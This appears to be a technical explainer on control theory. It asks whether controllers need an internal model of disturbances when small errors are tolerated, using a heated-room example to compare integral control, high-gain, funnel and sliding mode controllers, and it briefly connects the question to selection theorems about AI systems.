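# Exact and approximate regulation: whether a good controller still needs an internal model when small errors are allowed

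## Exact, practical and approximate regulation

Control theory studies how to keep a system on course despite outside disturbances. One of its best-known results, the internal model principle, concerns controllers that cancel those disturbances completely, so that the error falls to zero. In the 1970s, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham proved that such a controller must contain a model of the disturbances it cancels if it is to keep working when the controlled system changes slightly. Most working controllers only keep the error small, and some do so without any model. Engineers have long faced the practical question of how much of the principle still holds when small errors are allowed. The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because researchers cite the principle in arguments about what capable AI systems must contain.

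### The control loop

A heater with a thermostat is a simple control loop. Someone sets the thermostat to 20 °C on a cold day, and heat leaks out of the room. The room is the plant, the engineer's word for the system under control. The thermostat is the controller, and it sets the heater's output. The error is the room's temperature minus the set temperature, so a room at 19 °C has an error of −1 degree. The controller works by feedback. It measures the error and adjusts the heater to counteract it, which changes the room's temperature and so the next error.

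Gain is how strongly the controller acts per unit of error. Suppose a room leaks heat at a steady 1,500 watts, and its thermostat, set to 20 °C, delivers 1,500 watts for every degree the room is too cold. The room settles at 19 °C, where the heating matches the leak. With a gain of 15,000 watts per degree, it settles at 19.9 °C, since an error of a tenth of a degree is now enough to produce the same 1,500 watts. No gain brings the room to exactly 20 °C, because this thermostat delivers no heat at zero error.

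The leak depends on the weather, which the thermostat cannot influence. Control theorists describe such outside influences with an exosystem, a set of equations that generates the disturbances the controller has to cancel and the reference signals it has to follow. For a steady leak, the equation says that the leak does not change. For a leak that rises every night and falls every day, it is the equation of an oscillator with a period of 24 hours. The exosystem specifies the leak's pattern but not its size, so a controller built for steady leaks has to cope with 500 watts as well as with 1,500. The weather is not really a small set of equations, and *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) notes that Wonham has called the exosystem a "convenient fiction".

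In symbols, let x be the room's temperature minus 20 °C. Dividing each heat flow by the room's capacity to store heat turns watts into degrees per hour, and the room then obeys

dx/dt = u + d

where u is the controller's action and d is a disturbance that the controller cannot measure. The error is e = x. If a leak of 1,500 watts cools the room by 3 degrees an hour, then d = −3. (The leak shrinks a little as the room cools, which the equation ignores.) The plain thermostat is u = −kx, with gain k, and it brings the room to rest at x = d/k. A gain of 1,500 watts per degree is k = 3 in these units, which gives the error of −1 degree again.

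### Three grades of success

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, start from a slightly richer version of this plant, and they grade controllers by a long-run bound on the size of the error. Mathematicians write the quantity as limsup |e(t)| for t → ∞. It is the ceiling under which the error eventually settles, give or take a margin as thin as one likes. Early errors do not count, however large: a room that takes three hours to warm up can still earn the top grade. The grades are:

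- Exact regulation, which control theorists also call asymptotic regulation. The limsup is zero, so the error tends to zero as time goes on.
- Practical regulation. For every ε greater than zero that the designer may name, some setting of the controller keeps the limsup at or below ε.
- Approximate regulation. The limsup is at or below some ε, which may depend on the disturbance and on where the system started, and which the designer may have no means of shrinking.

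All three kinds of regulation also require every quantity in the loop to stay bounded. Without that condition, a controller could hold the room at 20 °C while some number in its memory grew until the device failed.

The plain thermostat achieves practical regulation against steady leaks. A gain of 150,000 watts per degree, for example, keeps the error within a hundredth of a degree. But the designer has to know the tolerance before choosing the gain, because no single gain meets every tolerance. In exact regulation, one controller with one setting meets them all. A cheaper thermostat that switches the heater on at 19.5 °C and off at 20.5 °C achieves only approximate regulation, because the temperature keeps rising and falling within a band whose width the manufacturer fixed.

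Designers often choose practical or approximate regulation deliberately. *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (2019) describes how they give up convergence to zero in return for robustness and a feasible design. Sometimes they have no choice. For nonlinear plants whose equations may change in form, not just in the values of a few coefficients, Bin, Astolfi and Marconi constructed a problem that no smooth controller with finite memory can solve exactly and robustly. They conclude that approximate regulation is the right goal in that setting.

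### Three things called a model

To hold x at zero in the example plant, the controller must also keep dx/dt at zero, which requires u = −d for as long as the error stays at zero. An internal model is a part of the controller that can generate this u by itself during that time. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the definition in symbols in *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*, a review of the field. The contents of the controller's memory, c, obey dc/dt = f(c, e), and the controller acts with u = h(c, e). When e is zero, these equations become dc/dt = f(c, 0) and u = h(c, 0), a system that runs without any input. The controller contains an internal model if this system, from a suitable starting state, produces the u that keeps the error at zero.

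The simplest example is integral control, in which the controller keeps a running total of past errors. The thermostat stores this total as z, where dz/dt = mx and m > 0, and its action is u = −kx − z. While the room is too cold, z falls and the heating rises. The system comes to rest only when x = 0 and z = d, with the room at 20 °C and the heater running at 1,500 watts. The internal model is the equation dz/dt = 0, which holds at zero error and can generate any constant.

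In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) observe that integral control underlies most industrial controllers. They stress that its internal model needs no calibration. The model's equation, dz/dt = 0, has no parameter that could be set wrongly. An internal model of the daily swing in the leak does have a parameter, the period, and if it is set to 23 hours instead of 24, the model generates the wrong signal. Sepulchre and colleagues regard an exact internal copy as unrealistic for complicated signals in a changing environment.

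A model of the plant, by contrast, would contain the rate at which the heater warms the room per watt. Researchers who study movement often use "internal model" to mean a model of the plant, which in their case is the body. *From internal models toward metacognitive AI* (2021) distinguishes forward models, which predict the result of a command, from inverse models, which compute the command needed for a desired result. The thermostat with a running total contains neither. It has no representation of the room's heat capacity, and the same device holds a larger room at 20 °C just as exactly.

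Some tasks do require a model of the plant. *Delayed Feedback Control Requires an Internal Forward Model* (2009) proves that, under suitable conditions, an optimal controller that receives delayed observations must incorporate a forward model. This result concerns delay, and the forward model differs from the signal generator of regulation theory. The distinction is clear when the plant and exosystem are linear. In nonlinear systems, the signal that holds the error at zero depends on both, so the internal model has to reflect both.

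A world model, in the everyday sense, is a broad picture of how one's surroundings work, which can be used to predict the results of actions that nobody has yet taken. In AI research, the term covers learned representations of hidden features of an environment. A world model of the house could be used to predict what would happen if somebody opened a window. The running total z can't be used this way, because it settles at the size of the leak and holds no information about where the leak comes from.

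*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle*, an essay on the principle's use in the theory of agents, illustrates the gap with two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. Both keep correct time, so the state of each can be read from the other, and by the principle's standard each models the other. But moving the hands of the Brighton clock has no effect on the Aberystwyth clock, and a world model ought to respond to changes in the world. This objection applies most strongly to an abstract version of the principle that uses only sets and functions and does not require the controller to act on anything. In an engineered loop, the error drives the internal model, so a change in the leak disturbs the temperature, which then resets z.

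Baltieri and colleagues found a limited formal connection between the control theorist's internal model and the beliefs that cognitive scientists attribute to brains. Whenever a controller has an internal model in the control theorist's sense, an observer can consistently interpret it as a Bayesian filter, a system that updates its beliefs about a hidden state as observations come in. However, the filter is degenerate, because observations never change its beliefs.

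Part of the confusion comes from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 that an internal model of reality lets people predict events before they happen. Sepulchre and colleagues quote him, as does Wonham (2018) in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*. But the theorem that Wonham helped to prove is about signal generators, while Craik was describing something close to a world model.

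### The principle and its origin

According to the internal model principle, a controller that drives its error to zero, and still does so after small changes in the plant, must use feedback of the error and contain an internal model of the exosystem's signals. Francis and Wonham (1976) described this internal model as "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals".

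By the 1930s, work at Bell Telephone Laboratories had put linear feedback on a firm mathematical footing, and engineers knew that feedback of the error alone reduces the final error only if the gain is high. They also knew that adding an internal model removes the final error entirely with moderate gain. Work in the 1970s showed that, for linear systems, only a controller with an internal model can keep regulation exact when the plant changes. Later authors extended the result to various nonlinear and abstract settings, each with its own assumptions, and Bin, Huang and colleagues now describe the principle as a template for many theorems.

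The condition about small changes, which control theorists call structural stability, rules out controllers that work only while the plant stays exactly the same. Someone who knew that the leak was exactly 1,500 watts could fix the heater at 1,500 watts, and the room would stay at 20 °C. But once the heater aged and gave 2 per cent less, the room would cool. The condition covers changes in the plant and assumes that the exosystem's equations stay fixed. Control theorists treat uncertainty about those equations as a separate problem, adaptive regulation.

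The other condition is exactness, which people tend to omit when they repeat the result. Wonham states the result informally as "a good controller incorporates a model of the dynamics that generate the signals" it has to track. A few paragraphs later he explains that "good" regulation means perfect tracking. By that definition, the thermostat that holds a room at 19.9 °C is not a good controller, and the theorem does not apply to it.

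### Why the question arises for AI

A selection theorem lets us infer something about a system's internal structure from the performance that a process such as evolution or machine-learning training selected it for. These theorems appeal to people who study AI safety because a developer can measure how well a trained system performs far more easily than work out its internal structure. The internal model principle looks like a selection theorem, because it reaches a conclusion about structure from a premise about performance. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) cites it as background, alongside Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem, an older claim that regulating a system requires modelling it.

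But training uses finite data and time, and no trained system is exact. Nayebi observes that the earlier results rest on strong axioms, cover only specialized and exactly optimal regulation, or don't establish what the system must represent. He instead offers selection theorems for imperfect agents. These assume low average regret, where regret is the gap between the best achievable success rate and the agent's own.

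*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* raises the same difficulty from the engineer's side, since the tracking error in real control systems gets small but never reaches zero. Baltieri and colleagues point out that allowing a margin for error can undo one of the principle's assumptions. The theorem assumes that the controller runs by itself, without input, whenever the system is on target. If the target includes a margin and the system is noisy, the controller has to keep reacting to the noise to stay inside the margin, so it never runs by itself. It may still contain a model, but the theorem no longer proves that it must.

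*Seven ways to improve the internal model principle* suggests one possible repair, which is to count small errors as zero and a controller that nearly runs by itself as one that does. The paper doubts that this works for every system, since the rounded-off errors may compound in a chaotic one. It fails even for the heater. With a gain of 15,000 watts per degree, the plain thermostat keeps the room within a tenth of a degree of its target. If that error counts as zero, the principle implies that the thermostat has an internal model. But if someone disconnects the sensor and feeds the thermostat a steady reading of zero error, the heating stops.

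## Why zero error forces the controller to contain a model

When a room is exactly on target, the thermostat's sensor reads a steady zero, yet heat keeps leaking out. The internal model principle grows out of this observation. For the plant dx/dt = u + d and a controller that measures only the error, the argument takes three steps:

1. To keep the error at zero, the controller must act with u = −d at every moment.
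2. The controller's only input is now a constant zero. Its memory follows dc/dt = f(c, 0) and its action is u = h(c, 0). The leak appears in neither equation.
3. These two equations therefore generate −d by themselves, which makes them an internal model.

In exact regulation, the error tends to zero but may never reach it. Isidori and Marconi (2008), in *System Regulation and Design, Geometric and Algebraic Methods*, handle this by studying the motions that the loop approaches in the long run. These limiting motions exist because every quantity in the loop stays bounded. If the error tends to zero, it is exactly zero at all times along every limiting motion, so the three steps apply to these motions.

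The controller needs memory because each disturbance the exosystem can generate has at least one limiting motion of its own. The sensor reads zero error whether the leak is 500 or 1,500 watts, but the heater must deliver a different amount of heat in each case, and that difference can only come from the controller's state, c. A controller without memory, u = h(e), always outputs h(0) at zero error, so it can cancel only one size of leak.

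### A steady leak and a daily swing

Against steady leaks, the memory has to stand still at zero error, and it must be able to do so at a different value for each leak. The running total of integral control, dz/dt = mx, does this with a single number. Take k = 3 and m = 2, and switch the running total on in the room that the plain thermostat left at 19 °C. After t hours the error is

x = −2e^(−t) + e^(−2t)

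The room is 0.6 degrees too cold after one hour and about 0.01 degrees after five hours. Meanwhile, z approaches −3, the leak in degrees per hour.

Now let the leak also rise and fall by 500 watts, or 1 degree an hour, over each day. The running total cannot cancel this swing, because at zero error it stands still. With the same k and m, the temperature goes on swinging by about 0.13 degrees either side of the target. To remove the swing, the memory has to generate a sinusoid of frequency ω (here 2π divided by 24 hours) with any size and any timing. That takes two numbers, p and q:

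dp/dt = ωq,  dq/dt = −ωp + mx,  u = −kx − q

When x = 0, the first two equations describe an oscillator. The point (p, q) circles the origin once a day, so q rises and falls as a sinusoid. The radius of the circle sets the size of the sinusoid, and the starting point sets its timing. When ω = 0, q is the running total again, so integral control is an oscillator of frequency zero. The loop is stable for all positive k and m. A controller with both memories cancels both the steady leak and the daily swing.

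Astolfi, Praly and Marconi, in *Francis-Wonham nonlinear viewpoint in output regulation of minimum phase systems*, give a lemma that explains why the oscillation in the error disappears. If the oscillator and the error settle into a bounded motion that repeats with the oscillator's period, the error has no component at frequency ω. Such a component would drive the oscillator at its own frequency, and p and q would grow without limit. In a linear loop disturbed at ω, the settled error could contain only that frequency, so it is zero. In a nonlinear plant, the disturbance also causes oscillations at multiples of ω, which this oscillator does not remove.

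### The same argument in frequencies

Engineers often reach this conclusion through the controller's transfer function C(s). At s = iω, it gives the size and timing of the controller's response to an error that swings at frequency ω. In the example, a disturbance of size 1 at frequency ω leaves an error of size

1 / |iω + C(iω)|

This is zero only if C(iω) is infinite, which makes the loop gain (the controller's gain multiplied by the plant's) infinite too. A pole is a value of s at which a transfer function becomes infinite, so C must have a pole at iω. A controller with this pole can oscillate at frequency ω with no input, so the frequency argument leads to the same requirement as the three steps.

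The plain thermostat has C = k at every frequency and no pole. The running total adds m/s, which has a pole at s = 0, the frequency of a constant. The oscillator adds ms/(s² + ω²), which has poles at iω and −iω. If the manufacturer sets the oscillator to a 23-hour cycle by mistake, the controller's gain at the 24-hour frequency is about 86. This is much larger than the plain thermostat's gain of 3 but still finite, so the temperature still swings by about a hundredth of a degree.

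### The linear theorem

A linear plant can have many state variables, several heaters and several errors to remove at once. The controller has the form dc/dt = Gc + He and u = Kc + Le, where G, H, K and L are matrices. Francis and Wonham (1976) and Davison (1976) proved that when the controller keeps the loop stable, the error tends to zero, and still does after small changes in the plant's coefficients, if and only if G contains one copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output.

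Francis and Wonham showed that a controller must contain a model of the exosystem to achieve zero error. Davison showed that a controller with such a model can achieve it, using a design that Bin and colleagues describe in their review of the field. In this design, the error drives a replica of the exosystem, and a second component stabilizes the plant and the replica together.

*The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation* (Paunonen and Pohjolainen, 2014) spells out what a copy is. A mode of G is a pattern in which the memory can oscillate, or stand still, without input. With p regulated outputs, G needs at least p independent modes at each of the exosystem's frequencies. If the exosystem also generates ramps, such as a leak that grows steadily, each copy needs two integrators in series. The paper extends the theorem to plants described by partial differential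 equations and gives the example of a heat equation with control at the boundary and measurements at single points.

Two rooms in the same weather show why one copy is not enough. Suppose one room always leaks twice as much heat as the other. A single running total that drives the two heaters in the ratio 2 to 1 can hold both rooms at 20 °C. If someone then insulates one room slightly better, the ratio of the leaks changes, and the controller needs two running totals because no value of a single one cancels both leaks.

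Paunonen and Pohjolainen's proof of necessity follows the same idea. Take a disturbance that swings at frequency ω and wait until the loop has settled. Every quantity now swings at ω, so the memory is a fixed vector c multiplied by e^(iωt). At zero error, the memory's equation becomes

iωc = Gc

which means that c is a mode of G. The controller's action must also cancel the disturbance's effect on the outputs, so

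P(iω)Kc = −y

where P(iω) is the plant's gain at ω and y lists the disturbance's effect on each of the p outputs. Now change slightly how the disturbance enters the plant. Small changes of this kind can shift y in any direction in p dimensions, and for each resulting y some mode c must satisfy the equation. Since the equation is linear, G must have at least p independent modes at ω.

The number of copies therefore depends on which changes the controller has to tolerate. *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* (2016) shows that many controllers need fewer copies if they only have to tolerate a restricted class of changes. For example, the full set is unnecessary when there are more than two outputs but only two possible plants.

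### Controllers that escape the theorem

If an engineer installs a sensor that measures the leak directly, or computes its whole course in advance from a perfect forecast, the action u = −kx − d gives dx/dt = −kx, and the error decays to zero for every pattern of leak. This controller has no memory and does not generate the cancelling signal, which comes from outside. Requiring that the controller receive only the error excludes this case. Isidori and Marconi consider it unrealistic to expect real-time measurements of the disturbance. If designers know nothing about the disturbance, they can at best bound the error. Internal models suit the case in between, where the disturbance is not measured but belongs to a known family.

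Precomputed cancellation, like a fixed heater setting, fails once the heater ages. If the heater loses 2 per cent of its output, the plant becomes dx/dt = 0.98u + d. With k = 3 and a leak of 1,500 watts, the room settles about 0.02 degrees too cold. A thermostat with a running total corrects for the loss by moving z from −3 to −3.06, which returns the room to exactly 20 °C. Wonham similarly divides the principle into two assertions. The first is that perfect regulation implies an internal model if the controller receives only the error. The second drops that assumption and instead requires regulation to continue despite changes in the plant.

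Sometimes the plant itself supplies the model. A plain thermostat with k = 3 brings a perfectly insulated room exactly to any set temperature. The thermostat needs no memory, because the room keeps whatever temperature it has reached and the controller only has to generate u = 0. But if the room loses 3 per cent of the difference from the outdoor temperature each hour, and it is 0 °C outside, the same thermostat set to 20 °C brings the room only to 19.8 °C.

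Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO Systems*, has a short proof that rules out such help from the plant. (MIMO systems have multiple inputs and outputs.) Laakkonen counts a controller as robust only if it regulates every plant that it stabilizes. Let θ be the transfer function that generates a reference signal. By varying the plant, he shows that

θ = A + BC

where A and B are stable, so neither has a pole at the frequency of a lasting signal. θ does have one, and it can only come from C. The proof of necessity uses reference signals alone, so a controller that follows changing references robustly needs the model even if nothing disturbs the plant.

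The theorem also assumes that the controller is smooth. Instead of the heater, the room could have a unit that heats at 5 degrees an hour whenever the room is too cold and cools at the same rate whenever it is too warm. Against a leak of 3 degrees an hour, the room would warm from 19 °C to 20 °C in half an hour and stay there. In the idealized equations, the unit then switches infinitely fast and spends 80 per cent of the time heating, so its net heating averages exactly 3 degrees an hour.

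Engineers call this sliding mode control. It cancels any leak below 5 degrees an hour, still works after small changes in the plant, and stores nothing. Step 2 of the argument fails here because the unit has no single definite action at zero error. But a real unit takes time to switch, so the temperature fluctuates around the target and regulation is only approximate. Bin and colleagues limit their study of robustness to continuous plants and controllers, and Wonham suggests that a version of the principle might still be provable for sliding mode control.

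The remaining assumption is that the controller's equations do not change with time. A controller with a clock can look up sin ωt and cos ωt and keep two running totals, α and β:

dα/dt = mx sin ωt,  dβ/dt = mx cos ωt,  u = −kx − α sin ωt − β cos ωt

At zero error, α and β are constant, so the memory contains no oscillator. But α sin ωt + β cos ωt obeys the same equations as q in the oscillator above, and the two controllers behave identically. The clock contains the model of the daily rhythm. A controller whose equations do not change with time must store that model in its own memory.

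### Signal detection instead of structural stability

Structural stability suits engineers, who can separate the controller from the plant and alter the plant, but biologists studying a living cell may be unable to do either. With such systems in mind, the mathematician Eduardo Sontag proved a nonlinear version that requires neither in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003). He assumes instead that a sudden change in the disturbance shows up in the output, a property he calls signal detection. Some extra condition is necessary because a system whose output is zero for every input regulates perfectly and contains no model. Sontag notes that control engineers would want the reverse of signal detection, since ideally a car's passengers would not notice a bump in the road.

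The whole system is dx/dt = f(x) + d·g(x), with output y = h(x). Signal detection means that, for some positive integer r, the disturbance d has no direct effect on y or its first r − 1 derivatives, while the r-th derivative equals b(x) + a(x)d, with a(x) never zero. The room with a running total meets this condition with r = 1, because dx/dt = −kx − z + d. The room with the leak sensor does not, because the sensor's correction removes d from the equation. Signal detection therefore excludes perfect precomputed cancellation, as structural stability does.

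The theorem also requires the exosystem to keep returning close to its earlier states, as an oscillator does. Two more conditions on f and g hold automatically for linear systems, but Sontag calls them quite strong for nonlinear ones. Under these conditions, if the system drives its output y to zero for every disturbance in the family, a change of coordinates separates out a part of the system, with state z, whose only input is y. While y is zero, this part can generate every disturbance in the family.

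The proof starts from limiting motions, as Isidori and Marconi's does. For each disturbance there is a motion along which y, and therefore its r-th derivative, is always zero. This means b + ad = 0, so d = −b/a. Along this motion a and b depend only on z, and z evolves without input, so z alone reproduces the disturbance. In the heated room d = z, where z is again the running total.

For linear systems, Sontag also gives a shorter proof using polynomials. If a system suppresses a disturbance at frequency ω, its transfer function from disturbance to output must be zero at iω. Polynomial division shows that a subsystem driven by the output must therefore have a pole at iω.

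### What a small error changes

All these proofs need the error to be exactly zero, at least along the limiting motions. A small nonzero error still carries information about the leak. With a gain of 15,000 watts per degree, the plain thermostat's error halves from −0.1 to −0.05 degrees when the leak halves from 1,500 to 750 watts. The error is proportional to the leak, so the thermostat gets the right heating by multiplying the error by its gain. Step 2 then fails, because the controller's input is no longer a constant zero and the cancelling signal can come from e instead of c.

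The equation for the memory shows what becomes possible. If the error also swings at frequency ω, iωc = Gc becomes

(iω − G)c = He

and c no longer has to be a mode of G. A small e is enough if the controller amplifies it strongly, through a large H or L. It is also enough if G has a mode close to ω, because the left side can then be small even when c is not.

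## How high gain keeps the error small without a model

A thermostat without memory can hold a room as close to 20 °C as anyone likes, provided its gain is high enough. With u = −kx, the example plant dx/dt = u + d becomes

dx/dt = −kx + d

The effect of the starting temperature fades as e^(−kt). A steady disturbance then leaves an error of d/k, and a disturbance that swings with amplitude A at frequency ω leaves an error that swings with amplitude

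A / √(k² + ω²)

The table gives the size of the error in degrees for three disturbances: a steady leak of 1,500 watts (3 degrees an hour), a daily swing of 500 watts (1 degree an hour), and a 500-watt swing that repeats every six minutes, as might happen if people kept opening a door.

| Gain k | Watts per degree | Steady leak | Daily swing | Six-minute swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
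| 100 | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0010 |

Even at the highest gain, the heater needs to supply only 1,500 watts once the room has settled, when the error is 0.003 degrees. But if the room started one degree too cold, the heater would need to supply 500,000 watts. In practice, heater power, delay and sensor noise all limit the gain.

The same gain works against a disturbance d of any shape, as long as its size never exceeds a bound D. Whenever the error is larger than D/k, the term kx is larger than d and drives the room back towards its target, so the error eventually settles within D/k. To meet a tolerance ε, the designer sets k = D/ε. If the leak never exceeds 4 degrees an hour, for example, k = 400 keeps the error within a hundredth of a degree. This is practical regulation, and it requires no description of the exosystem.

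A designer who relies on high gain therefore has to know how large the disturbance can get but can ignore its period, whereas a designer who uses an oscillator as an internal model has to know the period but not the size.

### The error as a copy of the disturbance

To keep the error small, the thermostat must still deliver something close to −d. Differentiating u = −kx shows how it does so:

du/dt = −k(u + d)

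The control u follows −d with a lag of about 1/k hours, which is six minutes for k = 10 and 36 seconds for k = 100. For the daily swing, a gain of 10 gives u 99.97 per cent of the required amplitude.

The error, x = −u/k, is a scaled-down copy of the disturbance, which the thermostat amplifies back to full size. Raising the gain k makes the error smaller but amplifies it more, so the thermostat's output u hardly changes. If the error were exactly zero, the thermostat would have nothing to amplify and its output would be zero.

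### Gains that adjust themselves

A designer who does not know D cannot calculate k in advance. In the 1980s, control theorists tried the rule dk/dt = x², which raises the gain for as long as an error remains. Without disturbances, the error tends to zero and the gain levels off.

With a disturbance, the gain may never level off. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, a survey of the field, demonstrate this on the same plant, dx/dt = u + d, with a disturbance that gradually approaches 3. Starting from an error of 1 and a gain of 0, they obtain

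x = (1 + t)^(−1/3),  k = 3(1 + t)^(1/3) − 3

The error tends to zero only because the gain grows without limit. If t is in hours, the error is still 0.34 degrees after a day. After a year it is 0.05 degrees, and the gain has reached about 59.

A method called λ-tracking avoids this problem by giving up exactness. The gain rises only while the error is larger than a tolerance the designer chooses, and it converges to a finite value. With a steady leak of 3 degrees an hour and a tolerance of 0.1 degrees, the gain ends up at 30 or more. Berger and colleagues consider the loss of exactness minor, because the designer can choose any tolerance above zero. Earlier adaptive controllers that tracked exactly included internal models, which made them complicated and restricted the reference signals they could follow.

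Lee and Trenn (2019), in *Asymptotic Tracking via Funnel Control*, point out two drawbacks of λ-tracking. It puts no limit on how large the error gets or how long it takes to shrink. The gain also never decreases, so it keeps amplifying measurement noise after the error has become small.

### The funnel controller

Both drawbacks disappear if the gain depends on how close the error is to a limit that the designer sets in advance. Ilchmann, Ryan and Sangwin (2002), in *Tracking with prescribed transient behaviour*, let the designer choose a function φ(t) and require the error to stay below 1/φ(t) in size at every moment. Plotted against time, this bound looks like a funnel: wide at first, then narrowing to the final tolerance. The simplest version of their controller is

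u = −k(t)e,  k(t) = 1 / (1 − φ(t)|e|)

The gain is 1 in the middle of the funnel and grows without limit as the error approaches the bound. Since the disturbance is bounded, the control outweighs both the disturbance and the narrowing of the funnel at some error short of the bound. The error cannot get past that point, so the gain stays finite.

Suppose that the bound for the room has levelled off at 0.1 degrees. If the leak is 3 degrees an hour, the room settles 0.097 degrees too cold, with a gain of 31. If the leak doubles, the gain rises to 61 and the error to only 0.098 degrees. With a fixed gain of 31, the error would double to 0.19 degrees. The designer of a funnel controller doesn't need to know D, because the gain adjusts to the disturbance.

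The original controller covered plants in which the control acts directly on the output's rate of change, as the heater does in the example. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2021), in *Funnel control of nonlinear systems*, extend it to plants of the form

y^(r) = f(d, T(y, …), u)

Here y is the output, y^(r) is its r-th derivative, and r is roughly how many times one must differentiate the output before the control appears. For the heated room, r = 1. If the heater is a radiator that takes time to warm up, r = 2, and the thermostat must also measure how fast the temperature is changing. T stands for the effects of past outputs, such as heat stored in the walls.

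The designer does not need the equations for f and T, or even the number of state variables, but the plant must meet two conditions. A bounded output must have only bounded effects inside the plant, and a strong enough control must be able to overcome any bounded disturbance, which is called the high-gain property. Many nonlinear plants qualify, including some with hysteresis or with delayed effects of past outputs. The controller can work even if the heater is wired backwards, so that a command to heat cools the room. To allow for this, its gain includes a factor such as s sin s, which takes large positive and large negative values as s grows, so the control can act in the right direction.

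Their main result, Theorem 1.9, applies to every plant in this class and to every reference signal that is bounded and has r bounded derivatives. If the error starts inside the funnel, then:

- the loop keeps running for all time, and the control and the output stay bounded;
- the error never exceeds a fixed fraction, smaller than 1, of the bound 1/φ(t);
- if φ grows without limit and the controller also receives the derivatives of the reference signal up to order r − 1, the error tends to zero.

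### A conflict with the principle

The last guarantee looks like a counterexample to the internal model principle. A single controller drives the error to zero for a whole class of plants, so the error still goes to zero if the plant changes slightly. Yet the controller contains nothing that could generate the reference signal or the disturbance.

Berger and colleagues discuss this apparent anomaly in their 2021 paper, recalling Mark Twain's story of a Mississippi pilot who taught him to steer by the shape of the river in his head and ignore the shape he saw. A funnel controller, by contrast, acts only on present measurements.

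If φ is bounded, they see no conflict with the internal model principle, because the funnel then keeps some minimum width and the theorem guarantees only approximate regulation, whereas the principle is about exact regulation. They are right, and this case covers nearly all practical uses of funnel control.

The case of unbounded φ is harder because regulation is exact. They cite Wonham's informal summary, that every good regulator must incorporate a model of the outside world, and argue that the funnel controller "cannot be deemed 'good'". It has to compute φ(t)e(t), the product of a number that grows without limit and one that shrinks to zero, which a computer cannot do reliably for long.

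Lee and Trenn had already found a way to keep the gain itself bounded. Researchers had widely assumed that a funnel could not close completely without an internal model. When Ilchmann and Ryan (2006), in *Asymptotic tracking with prescribed transient behaviour for linear systems*, let the bound shrink to zero, they added such a model, and in return had to restrict the references to signals such as constants, sinusoids and their sums. Lee and Trenn showed that the model was unnecessary. They write ψ for the width of the funnel and use the control

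u = −e / (ψ − |e|) = −η / (1 − |η|),  η = e/ψ

The first expression has a gain of 1/(ψ − |e|), which grows without limit as the funnel closes. The second describes the same control, but its gain, 1/(1 − |η|), depends only on how much of the funnel's width the error takes up. In one example, the plant is dy/dt = 2 + sin t + u, the target is zero and the funnel shrinks as e^(−3t). By t = 2 the first gain has reached the hundreds, while the second stays below 5. The control settles on −(2 + sin t), exactly what a model of the disturbance would have generated.

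Rewriting the formula does not remove the practical difficulty, because the controller still has to divide one quantity by another as both shrink toward zero. Take a funnel for the room that starts 1 degree wide and halves every hour. Against a leak of 3 degrees an hour, the error settles at three quarters of the funnel's width, and against a leak of 2 it settles at two thirds. After a day, these two errors differ by about five billionths of a degree. The thermostat would have to measure that difference to supply the right power, which is 1,500 watts for the larger leak and 1,000 for the smaller. Lee and Trenn themselves say that, given the inaccuracy of measurements, the difference between exact and practical tracking is "only academic".

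The 2023 survey gives a different reason for not calling the controller good. Berger and colleagues now say that a good regulator should withstand small disturbances, noise and modelling errors. They note that when φ is unbounded, some disturbances of arbitrarily small total energy push the error out of the funnel. In the room, a sudden temperature jump of a thousandth of a degree could do this after about ten hours. Once the error is outside, ψ − |e| is negative, and the formula drives the temperature further from its target.

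These replies are good reasons not to build such a controller, but they defend the principle only by narrowing it to controllers that are robust to jolts and measurement errors. The original theorem did not require that robustness. The closing funnel lacks it, but still tracks perfectly, which is what Wonham meant by "good", and continues to do so after small changes in the plant.

The proof suggests a more precise way to state the restriction. Suppose the controller stores the funnel's width ψ in its memory and lets it decay according to dψ/dt = −λψ. The controller's equations then do not change with time, and every quantity in the loop stays bounded. The memory also contains no hidden model, unlike that of the controller that looked up sin ωt from a clock, because ψ shrinks in the same way whatever the leak does.

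The control −x/(ψ − |x|) is undefined when x and ψ are both zero. Its value near that point depends on the ratio x/ψ, which can approach any value between −1 and 1 as both go to zero. The proof that zero error requires an internal model determines the control from the memory at zero error, so it assumes the control is continuous there. The closing funnel violates this assumption, and the ratio still contains the information about the leak as x and ψ go to zero.

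### Exactness by switching

Sliding mode control violates the same assumption more obviously, because its control jumps at zero error. The unit that always heats or cools at 5 degrees an hour in effect has infinite gain at zero error, so it can hold the room exactly on target without memory. If a designer replaces the jump with a steep line, so that the unit reaches full power at an error of 0.01 degrees, it becomes an ordinary thermostat with k = 500 near the target. A leak of 3 degrees an hour then leaves an error of 0.006 degrees.

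*Controlled functional differential equations* (Ryan, Sangwin and Townsend, 2009) combines switching with a funnel in one design that covers both approximate and exact tracking. The designer sets the tolerance above zero for approximate tracking or to zero for exact tracking. With zero tolerance the control may be discontinuous, but both it and the gain remain bounded.

The analysis of this case uses differential inclusions, which allow a range of rates of change at a point where an ordinary differential equation allows only one. For example, when the room is exactly on target, the idealized unit may take any value of u between −5 and 5. Only u = −d keeps the room there, so if the room stays on target, u must be the signal that cancels d.

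The two routes to exactness can also be combined. Lee and Trenn note that the funnel could close at some finite time, which would bring the error to zero. Their control law no longer works from that moment, so another controller, such as a sliding mode controller, has to take over.

### Putting the model back

Even specialists in funnel control have found reasons to add an internal model. Berger, Hackl and Trenn (2023), in *Asymptotic tracking by funnel control with internal models*, observe that the error in an ordinary funnel controller often stays close to the bound. The gain is then large, so the controller amplifies sensor noise along with the error. Narrowing the funnel to zero would make this worse. They also point out that engineers usually know what kind of reference signal the plant must follow, and that funnel control does not use this knowledge.

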